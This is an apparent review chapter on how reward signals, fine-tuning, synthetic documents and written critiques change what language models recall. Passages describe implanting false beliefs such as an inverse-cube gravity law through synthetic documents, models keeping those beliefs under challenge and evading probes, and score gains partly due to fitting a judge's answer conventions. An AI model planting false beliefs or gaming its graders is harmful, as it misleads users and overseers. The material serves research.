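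Over many attempts, filler text could not match real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. In the Nepal example, the model named the tenth king when given the names of the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler text of the same length.

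The intermediate facts a model recalls on the way to an answer can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this gap exists because hard questions cause errors in both the intermediate facts and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. In training, a reward for a correct answer therefore also reinforces any false facts recalled in the same rollout.

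### Training on right and wrong alone

When a model reasons before answering, it is hard to tell whether a reward has improved its recall or its reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, therefore had models give short answers without any reasoning. The questions were closed-book, so the models had no documents or search tool. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the answer key and accepted different wordings of the same answer.

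The team used GRPO to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, with five rollouts per question and eight passes through the data. Natural Questions contains real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. TriviaQA is a trivia collection, PopQA has many questions about obscure people and things, and SimpleQA is deliberately difficult. The team trained the models on each set in separate runs, using 10,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA.

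To find out whether recall had improved in general, the team had to test the model on facts that the training questions didn't ask for. For every test question, they searched for similarly worded training questions and had a language model judge whether any of them asked for the same fact. If one did, they removed the test question. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. They kept test questions that shared an answer with a training question but asked for a different fact, such as when one asked who wrote the Harry Potter books and the other asked who created the character Hermione Granger.

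The table gives accuracy on the remaining test questions before and after training.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

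Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points on average across the first three sets. It did not improve on SimpleQA, where the changes were all below one point and went in both directions, as chance would produce with about 2,200 questions. Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches the average of all twelve comparisons in the table. Without SimpleQA, the average would be about 36%.

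Other ways of training on the same questions and answers improved accuracy much less. On Natural Questions, where reinforcement learning added 13 to 16 points, supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.6 points. The models learned the answers they were shown but hardly improved on other questions. DPO, which trained the models to prefer the correct answer to their most frequent wrong one, added at most 1.5 points. Fine-tuning the models on their own correct answers added 2.5 to 6.6 points, but the Llama model's performance later collapsed. Only reinforcement learning both used the models' own answers and made the wrong ones less likely, and Yang and colleagues think its advantage comes from this combination.

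Although a verdict carries less information than a written answer, in this experiment verdicts did much more for the questions that nobody had marked.

The results also held with a different training method and a larger model. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, performed about as well as GRPO, and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Extra computation at answering time could not replace the training. Taking the most frequent of 32 answers helped very little, and asking the model to think step by step helped inconsistently.

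### Which answers came back

If training makes stored facts easier to reach, it should mostly fix wrong answers to questions that the model was already close to getting right. Yang and colleagues tested this on questions that the untrained model got wrong in greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token. Before training, they sampled 128 further answers to each question and counted how many were correct, a number they call the question's accessibility.

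The repair rate rose steeply with accessibility. Training repaired about 52% of the questions for which 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and about 84% of those for which at least 65 had been correct. The trained models also correctly answered 6–13% of the questions for which no sample had been correct. These were test questions, so training had not rewarded correct answers to them.

The pass@k curves show the same shift. After training, the model often did as well with one or two attempts as it had with 16 or 32 before. The curves converged as the number of attempts rose towards $k=256$. Given enough attempts, the untrained model could usually produce the answers that the trained model gave in the first one or two.

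Choosing the answer that a model gives most often, by voting, barely raised accuracy. Training therefore had to make correct answers more likely than wrong ones that had previously ranked above them. Making each model more confident in its most common answer would not have been enough. For the Tordesillas question, this would mean that 1494 becomes more likely than 1493. The experiments measured only the models' answers, so they don't show what inside a model produces this change on questions outside its training.

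### The sampling barrier

Since a reward can reinforce only what the model writes, the number of rollouts matters. In this experiment each question received five in each of eight passes, or 40 in total. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and $p$ stays the same, the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{40}.$$

For an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, this is about 4%. It would take almost 700 rollouts to have an even chance of seeing the answer at least once. With 128 samples taken before training, it would go unseen 88% of the time.

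| Probability of the right answer | Chance that 128 samples miss it | Chance that 40 rollouts include it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5% | 61% |
| 1% | 28% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 0.004% |

Failing to find an answer in 128 samples is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model can't produce it. At 95% confidence, zero successes are compatible with a true probability of up to about 2.3% per sample, and an answer with a probability of 2.3% would probably turn up in training.

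This helps explain the most unexpected result in *Beyond Reasoning*. Yang and colleagues divided the training questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how many of 128 sampled answers were correct, then trained separate models on equally large subsets. Training on questions with at least 65 correct answers produced 31% of the gain from the full training set, and training on those with 3 to 64 produced 70%. Training on questions with no correct answers produced about 83%, although these made up only about 18% of the full training data. Training on the last two subsets together matched the full gain.

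Easy questions teach little because the answers in a group are often all correct. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time, 77% of its groups of five contain only correct answers. A correct answer has a much stronger effect when it is rare. When one answer in five is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2, compared with 0.5 for each correct answer when four in five are correct.

The model can also improve on the hard questions without first getting each one right. If a subset contains 1,800 questions and each rollout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, about 72 of the 72,000 rollouts in the whole run will be correct. Most questions never get a correct answer, but reinforcing the correct answers to the others can change how the model answers the rest. Probabilities did rise without direct reinforcement on the repaired test questions, and a similar rise here would make further successes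 more likely later in the run. The average reward on the hardest subset did start near zero and climb steadily.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a different task, where models had to decide when to side with the evidence they were given. In each run, the model learned a new action only after that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts. The required number could be calculated before training, and it held across learning rates, versions of GRPO and model sizes.

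If the model answers 1494 once in ten attempts, the historian will probably get to judge that answer. If it does so only once in a million, the developer needs to write a better prompt, have the model reason before answering, or use the historian's written correction.

### Whether training added any facts

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning unlocked knowledge the models already had and did not add new facts. The evidence for this is good on the test questions, because the training data did not include the facts they tested, and a reward of 0 or 1 for some other question could hardly convey them. A few may have followed from related facts in the training data, as with Harry Potter and Hermione Granger, but this seems unlikely to explain gains of ten points or more.

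The failure on SimpleQA fits this conclusion. The team's explanation, that rewards were too rare, can't be the whole reason, because models trained on the other question sets were rewarded often and still did not improve on SimpleQA. A simpler explanation is that models of this size don't hold most of the facts it tests. In the Wikipedia test, Gemma3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters encoded only 43% and 64% of the facts, and SimpleQA is probably harder.

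The pass@k curves are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model can eventually reach an answer that its weights don't contain. If a question asks for a year and the model guesses evenly among 50 plausible years, 256 samples will include the right one more than 99% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem in EntityQuestions by choosing questions with very many possible answers, such as names of people. Yang and colleagues present their counts as a practical measure of how easily the model produces an answer, and say that the counts can't prove whether a fact is stored. A test with the original passage, like the one for the Wikipedia facts, would come closer to proving it.

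The same caution applies to test questions that the models got right after 128 failures. The team interprets the correct answers as deeply suppressed facts, but some may have had a probability of 1 or 2% all along, and others may be lucky guesses by a model whose guesses have changed.

The conclusion is less secure for the training questions. If a model guesses among 50 years and happens to write the right one, the reward makes that year more likely. After a few repetitions, the model may answer correctly every time, having learned the fact from the feedback. Choosing one year out of 50 takes only about six bits. The rising reward on the hardest training questions may include many such cases, and the published results don't separate them from recovered memories. So when the historian marks rollouts about Tordesillas, the model could learn 1494 from her verdicts without having stored the date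 before, if it guesses that year at some point.

### Recall or answer conventions

The models may also have learned what kind of answer the graders wanted. Suppose the answer key dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to "7 June 1494". A model that answers "1494" knows the year, but a strict judge may mark it wrong for leaving out the day and month. After enough verdicts, the model could learn to give full dates. Its score would then rise on questions it had never seen, even though its recall had not improved. This explanation also predicts that pass@k curves converge, because the model would occasionally have given the full date before receiving feedback.

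A check by human graders suggests that this happened to some extent. Yang and colleagues had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The automated judge accepted 45 answers from before training and 59 from after, a gain of 14, while the people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The judge wrongly rejected 11 correct answers before training and 5 afterwards, so about two fifths of the measured improvement came from answers that had become easier for it to recognise. The team cites the closer agreement after training as evidence against reward hacking, and the judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected. But the closer agreement also means that the judge's figures overstate the gain. This correction is rough because there were only 100 answers at each stage, and the human figures alone could not rule out a much smaller or larger improvement.

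On Natural Questions, though, fine-tuning on the reference answers taught the models almost nothing that generalized. Those answers follow the conventions exactly, so fine-tuning should have worked well if conventions were the main lesson. But on PopQA, fine-tuning produced between 73% and 96% of the gain from reinforcement learning, so much of that gain may come from learning which kinds of answer the questions expect.

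An exact-match reward is another way to separate the two explanations. It rewards an answer only if its wording matches the key, apart from minor details, so it should favour conventions even more strongly. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.7 points with this reward, compared with 12.7 to 16.2 points with the judge. This counts against the idea that the models mainly learned to copy the wording of the key. It doesn't rule out subtler conventions, such as how precise a date should be. Exact match also rejects many correct answers, so the models may have received too few rewards to learn much.

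Transfer between question sets also suggests that training improved recall. After training on one set, the models improved on nearly all the others except SimpleQA, even with overlapping facts removed. Habits specific to Google searches would not help much with trivia. But every set used the same instructions, the same judge and the same short form of answer, so shared conventions could have transferred too. The SimpleQA result doesn't rule this out, because scores there were too low for a change in conventions to show clearly. If the judge went from accepting 80% of the correct answers to accepting 92%, as in the human check, a score of 4% would rise by only about half a point.

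A separate experiment shows how much form can matter. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, on TriviaQA, this time with reasoning. They gave 1 point for an exact match and 0.5 for a longer answer that contained the right one, with a small penalty for the wrong format, so they directly rewarded form as well as the fact. They graded the results by exact match and by a looser measure that picks out the model's main answer and checks whether it contains the correct one.

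| Questions | Exact match | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points and the looser measure by 9.9, so reporting only exact match would make the improvement in recall look almost three times as large. The ratio was about the same on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, so its tendency to answer briefly and its better recall both carried over. On SimpleQA, the gain on the looser measure was not statistically significant.

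Some of the remaining gain is clearly more than a change of form. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model answered Abdul Hamid, and the trained model answered Rudyard Kipling. But Ma and Hewitt could not find a consistent improvement in the reasoning. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner. Its accuracy on competition maths rose from 80.9% to 83.9%. Trivia facts cannot explain that rise, so training must also have changed something about how the model answers questions in general.

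## Facts the model does not hold

If a model has never stored a fact and is unlikely to guess it, marking its answers right or wrong gives training nothing to reinforce, so the historian has to write the fact down. Suppose she corrects an answer about an obscure treaty with the sentence "The witness to the treaty was Diogo Pais". (The name is invented and represents the kind of detail that survives only in a regional archive.) In supervised fine-tuning, the part of the loss that concerns the fact is

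$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{Diogo Pais} \mid \text{question},\ \text{The witness to the treaty was}).$$

After enough repetitions, the model will complete the sentence reliably. But the loss directly trains it to produce the name only at that point in the sentence, not to answer "Which treaty did Diogo Pais witness?" or to list everyone who attended two particular treaties. Whether it can use the fact for those tasks depends on how the update generalises.

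In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which a model can use whatever the wording, from memorisation, which is tied to particular training sentences. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and tested them on wordings withheld from training for each person, so a model could score well only if it had learned the fact. Earlier work on such biographies had found that models need to see a fact in varied wordings to acquire this kind of knowledge.

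### The reversal curse

Training on many wordings of a fact can still leave a large gap in what a model learns. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on short sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in 30 different wordings, always putting the description before the name for 30 of the facts and the name first for another 30. They also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

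They then asked about the facts in wordings that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The model handled new wordings well, so it had learned more than a string of words. The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Yet the model could name Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* but could not say what Uriah Hawthorne had composed. After training on sentences with the name first, models that were given a description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, other training settings and more data made no difference.

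GPT-4 could easily reverse such a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores. The failure is also specific to order, since 30 wordings in the same order did not help. If the historian wants the model to answer both "Who witnessed the treaty?" and "What did Diogo Pais witness?", it is safest to write the fact in both orders.

Developers can also change the training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reported far better results on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that the training objective matters. GLM, which has a different objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%.

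These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and their results may not carry over in full to current models. Berglund's team also found that GPT-4 could name the parents of real celebrities 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, GPT-5 did only somewhat worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. That may be because well-known facts appear on the web in both orders. This would not help with a fact that appears in the training data only in an expert's correction.

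### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also damage what it already knew. This finding comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The team fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about places, people, books and companies.

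The researchers first had to find out which facts were new to the model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions. For each set, they collected one greedy answer (the most probable one) and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
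|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% |

The "Unknown" category could still include a fact that the model produces once in several hundred attempts. But after fine-tuning on other questions, accuracy on Unknown test questions never exceeded 3.2%, so few of these facts were easy for the model to produce.

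The team built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that stage, leaving out the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training example, and its accuracy on new questions was lower when the data contained more Unknown facts. A model trained only on Unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that PaLM had originally answered correctly every time.

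A simple formula described test accuracy (in percent) across all the runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of training examples of each type that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Learning Unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set is therefore associated with a drop of about 0.8 points. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, on kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead to more wrong answers about who founded a company.

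Experts correct what the model gets wrong, so their corrections probably contain more facts the model does not hold than a random set of questions does. Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but mainly because the model hasn't yet learned the corrections.

Corrections to facts the model half knows are more promising. Training on MaybeKnown facts alone gave the best results, with 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for training on HighlyKnown facts. Nearly all of the advantage was on other facts that the model had only partly known.

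The team also tried replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training set Unknown, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8% at the early stop, and it no longer fell with further training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. A developer who cares most about avoiding false statements might accept that, although the model still wouldn't know the answers to the Unknown questions.

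Gekhman's team tested only one model. Zucchet and colleagues found similar damage in a model of about 44 million parameters, which they followed from the start of training. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then stalled while it developed the internal connections for looking up a person's details, and the stall lasted longer when the data contained more people. It learned facts about individuals only after the stall, and at the same point it began giving confident false details about people it had never seen.

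When the team fine-tuned this model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped it recover later but didn't prevent the initial collapse. In PaLM, by contrast, the damage came as the model learned the new facts. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why the timing differed, but the small model's result suggests that stopping early may not always protect old knowledge.

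### Why old facts suffer

The damage may occur because a model that repeatedly has to give answers for which it has no basis learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Gekhman's team favoured this explanation, partly because the errors spread to unrelated kinds of question. Zucchet and colleagues instead found signs that new facts overwrite old ones. The attention layers, which move information between words, barely changed during fine-tuning. The collapse also appeared in a very simple network with no attention, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored.

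Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested these explanations against each other. They first repeated the earlier experiment with newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The training data contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and the test used other facts that the model already knew well before this training. In the main run, test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the team left out the unknown facts.

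Next, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the cause were a habit of answering without knowledge, or the model running out of space, both kinds should do similar harm. But with a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by up to 39 points, while identifiers lowered it by no more than 4.

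The team then made intermediate names by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of identifiers. They measured how closely the original model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities.

| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
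| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains this pattern. Suppose that the network stores each fact by linking a vector $k$ for the subject to a vector $u$ for the answer. Teaching it a new fact with answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a-\bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\ k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

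where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, Greece also becomes a likelier answer for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. An identifier overlaps with Milan much less, so it does little harm.

A habit could still play a part, since the model might learn to guess only about names that look real. But there is direct evidence of interference: the model's internal representations of held-out cities shifted by about 11% when it was trained on realistic names, compared with 5% when it was trained on identifiers. If interference is the main cause, the correction about Diogo Pais is most likely to damage what the model knows about people with similar names. Those people may well be other Portuguese figures,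 so the historian should check the answers in her own field first.

### Protecting old facts

Kaplan and colleagues offer two remedies, depending on whether the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. If not, the developer can update only the attention layers during training.

| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
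| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The model still learned to answer in the required format when only its attention layers were trained. A developer could use this method to teach a model the historian's concise style, but the model would not learn the witness's name.

To teach new facts as well, the team used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. As training continued on known and unknown facts together, they penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions:

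$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model still has to make the new answer likely, but the penalty limits unnecessary changes to its other predictions. Held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points). Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well. This fits the interference account, because a small change to the weights can still favour the wrong answer.

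The remedies also worked on more ordinary data. The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers where facts are incidental. Held-out accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. On a test of answer quality, self-distillation did slightly better than standard fine-tuning and attention-only training did slightly worse. Nobody has shown the same results in much larger models.

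### Many documents for one fact

To make a new fact usable in many situations, a developer can expand a single correction into a large set of documents. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the developer gives a language model a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. That model then writes news articles, textbook passages, papers and other documents set in that world, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were pretraining text.

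*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text to keep the model from raising the claim in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim. The claims ranged from minor invented events to "gravity follows an inverse cube law".

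The team tested how deeply the model had absorbed each claim. After teaching it that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, for instance, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents usually applied the claim in such tasks, as did models given the claim in their prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a method that directly changes selected weights to replace one fact, mostly did not.

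The team tested whether the models would stick to a false claim under pressure. In one test, the team told them that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference in a second trained model, Qwen3-32B.

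The least plausible claims held up worst. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The team also used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a statement is true from the model's internal activity. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Probes trained to detect implanted claims still detected most of them, but missed the most plausible ones. The model may have represented the detectable claims differently for reasons unrelated to truth, such as the unusual style of the synthetic documents. An expert's correction is true and usually plausible, so it should be closer to the claims that were easier to implant.

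The effect typically appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. To test how much variety mattered, the team kept the total at 40,000 and changed the number of document types. Paraphrases of a single text were enough for the model to answer direct questions about the claim, but it applied the claim in indirect tasks much more often when the documents were diverse. A historian who only asks the model who witnessed the treaty could therefore overestimate how well it can use her correction.

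Attributing the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference, but stating it clearly and consistently helped considerably. A developer may decide whether to use the historian's correction based on her credentials, but adding them to the training text probably won't make the model learn the correction better.

Conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of them. Results were worse when it trained only on the assistant's replies. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains only on these replies, and a corrected answer normally takes the form of one.

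This method also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. Scores on three general tests hardly changed, but the models became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time, so that it would treat any new fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts outside its training, it did so in 86% of answers, up from 9% before training. Compared with models trained on each fact separately, it kept more of its ability to recognise invented things but gave up the new facts more easily under pressure. Separate training may be worth the cost for a few important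 corrections. But at $80 per fact, the documents for a thousand facts would cost $80,000, and experiments with one fact at a time don't show how well so many would work together.

### Learning from written critiques

The historian might explain what is wrong with the answer instead of rewriting it. The model can use this critique to revise its answer, but the next user won't supply one. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore looked for ways to use critiques to improve a model's first answer.

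Their self-distillation method differs from the one that protects old facts. The model writes an answer, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more likely as a response to the original question, without the critique:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1)-\bar R_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\big].$$

Here $x_0$ is the question, $y_1$ the revised answer, $R(y_1)$ its reward and $\bar R_0$ the average reward of the first attempts. If eight first attempts all name the wrong witness, ordinary GRPO has nothing to reinforce. But if the critique gives the right name and all eight revisions use it, each revision gets a weight of 1. Comparing the revisions only with one another would give them all a weight of zero, so the team used the first attempts as the baseline.

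In feedback modelling, the other method, the model also learns to predict the critique from the question and its own answer. The words of the critique become training targets, so the model can learn from them even when every answer is wrong.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote the critiques. The table shows scores for the learner's first answers, written without access to a critique. LitBench rates stories from 1 to 10.

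| Task | Before training | GRPO with rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Including critiques in reinforcement learning was usually not enough. On Knights and Knaves, a model that practised revising its answers this way scored 35.2% on its first attempts, slightly below the model trained only on rewards. Binary Matrix, a third type of puzzle, was an exception, where the model that practised revising scored 95.0% and the rewards-only model 12.5%. The content of the critiques also mattered, since self-distillation worked less well when the team replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

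None of these tasks measures whether a model has learned new facts. The puzzles include everything needed to solve them, the maths problems test reasoning, and the writing tasks test quality. The results therefore show only that critiques written by a strong language model can teach skills. Song and colleagues did not use human experts.

In principle, either method could also teach a fact that the critique states. Self-distillation would train the model on a revision that contains the name Diogo Pais, and feedback modelling would train it on the historian's sentence. But both would fine-tune the model on a new fact, so it might learn the fact in only one order or lose similar facts.

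## Citing sources

A model with a search tool may not need to store the witness's name, because it can find the archive's page, read the name and quote it. The historian's second objection to the Tordesillas answer, that it should have cited the treaty itself, is about finding and quoting sources in this way. Feedback on sources can teach a model several things that look the same in a single answer.

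The model may get better at finding documents and quoting them correctly. It may learn which document a fact comes from, so it can name the document from memory. Or it may learn only what a citation looks like, with an author, a title and a year in the usual order, in which case it can cite a book that doesn't exist.

### Learning to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early model that backed up its answers with quotes. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to give a short claim, the title of a web page and a quote from that page. The system sent each question to Google Search and put text from the results into the model's context. The model didn't choose its own searches, so it only had to learn to read and quote.

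The team trained it in a loop. They first prompted Gopher with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Paid contractors picked the good ones, which gave about 5,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then compared pairs of the new model's answers, and the team used these comparisons, 33,242 in all, to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The team then collected ratings of the improved model and started again, completing four rounds for short answers and two more for longer explanations.

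For each answer, the contractors judged whether it was plausible and whether it was supported. A plausible answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply. A supported answer came with a quote that convinced the rater that the whole answer was true. Under the instructions, an answer was not supported if the rater knew it was false. A historian would therefore rate some answers differently from a contractor. If a school textbook wrongly gives 1493 for the treaty and the model quotes it exactly, the contractor would probably accept the answer and the historian would reject it.

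The model learned to quote quickly. After 60 steps of supervised fine-tuning, with 128 examples per step, it copied quotes exactly about 75% of the time on new data. Gopher could probably already copy text from its context, and the training mainly taught it when to do so and in what format. The team could also guarantee exact quotes without training, by restricting the model to words that appeared in the source. The ratings helped most with the harder task of choosing a quote that supports the claim.

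The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The short questions come from Natural Questions and the longer ones from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the "best of" rows, the model wrote many answers and the reward model chose one.

| Method | Short questions | Longer explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
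| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (longer) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points to the first answer on both sets of questions. The size of this gain is uncertain because the sets had only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of ±6 to 8 points. The best result on short questions, 80%, came from a model trained without reinforcement learning. The reward model improved that result by choosing among the answers, without changing the weights of the model that wrote them. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which left the reward model with less to choose from.

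The system could also use the reward model's score to decide when to say "I don't know". When it declined to answer the 30% of questions whose answers scored lowest, over 90% of the remaining short answers and over 80% of the longer ones were plausible and supported. This cut-off was applied after training and left the model unchanged, whereas a reward for abstaining would change it.

### Supported but false

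A quote can support a claim that isn't true. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, the model answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses with controversial books in them, and cited the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

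The format contributes to such errors. A true answer about Red Bull would need a page stating that the drink does not make people grow wings. Few people would write one, so a model that must always quote something does better by quoting the slogan. GopherCite could also give only one quote per answer. The reward model saw the quote but not the page it came from, so it could not detect whether the next sentence or other studies contradicted the claim.

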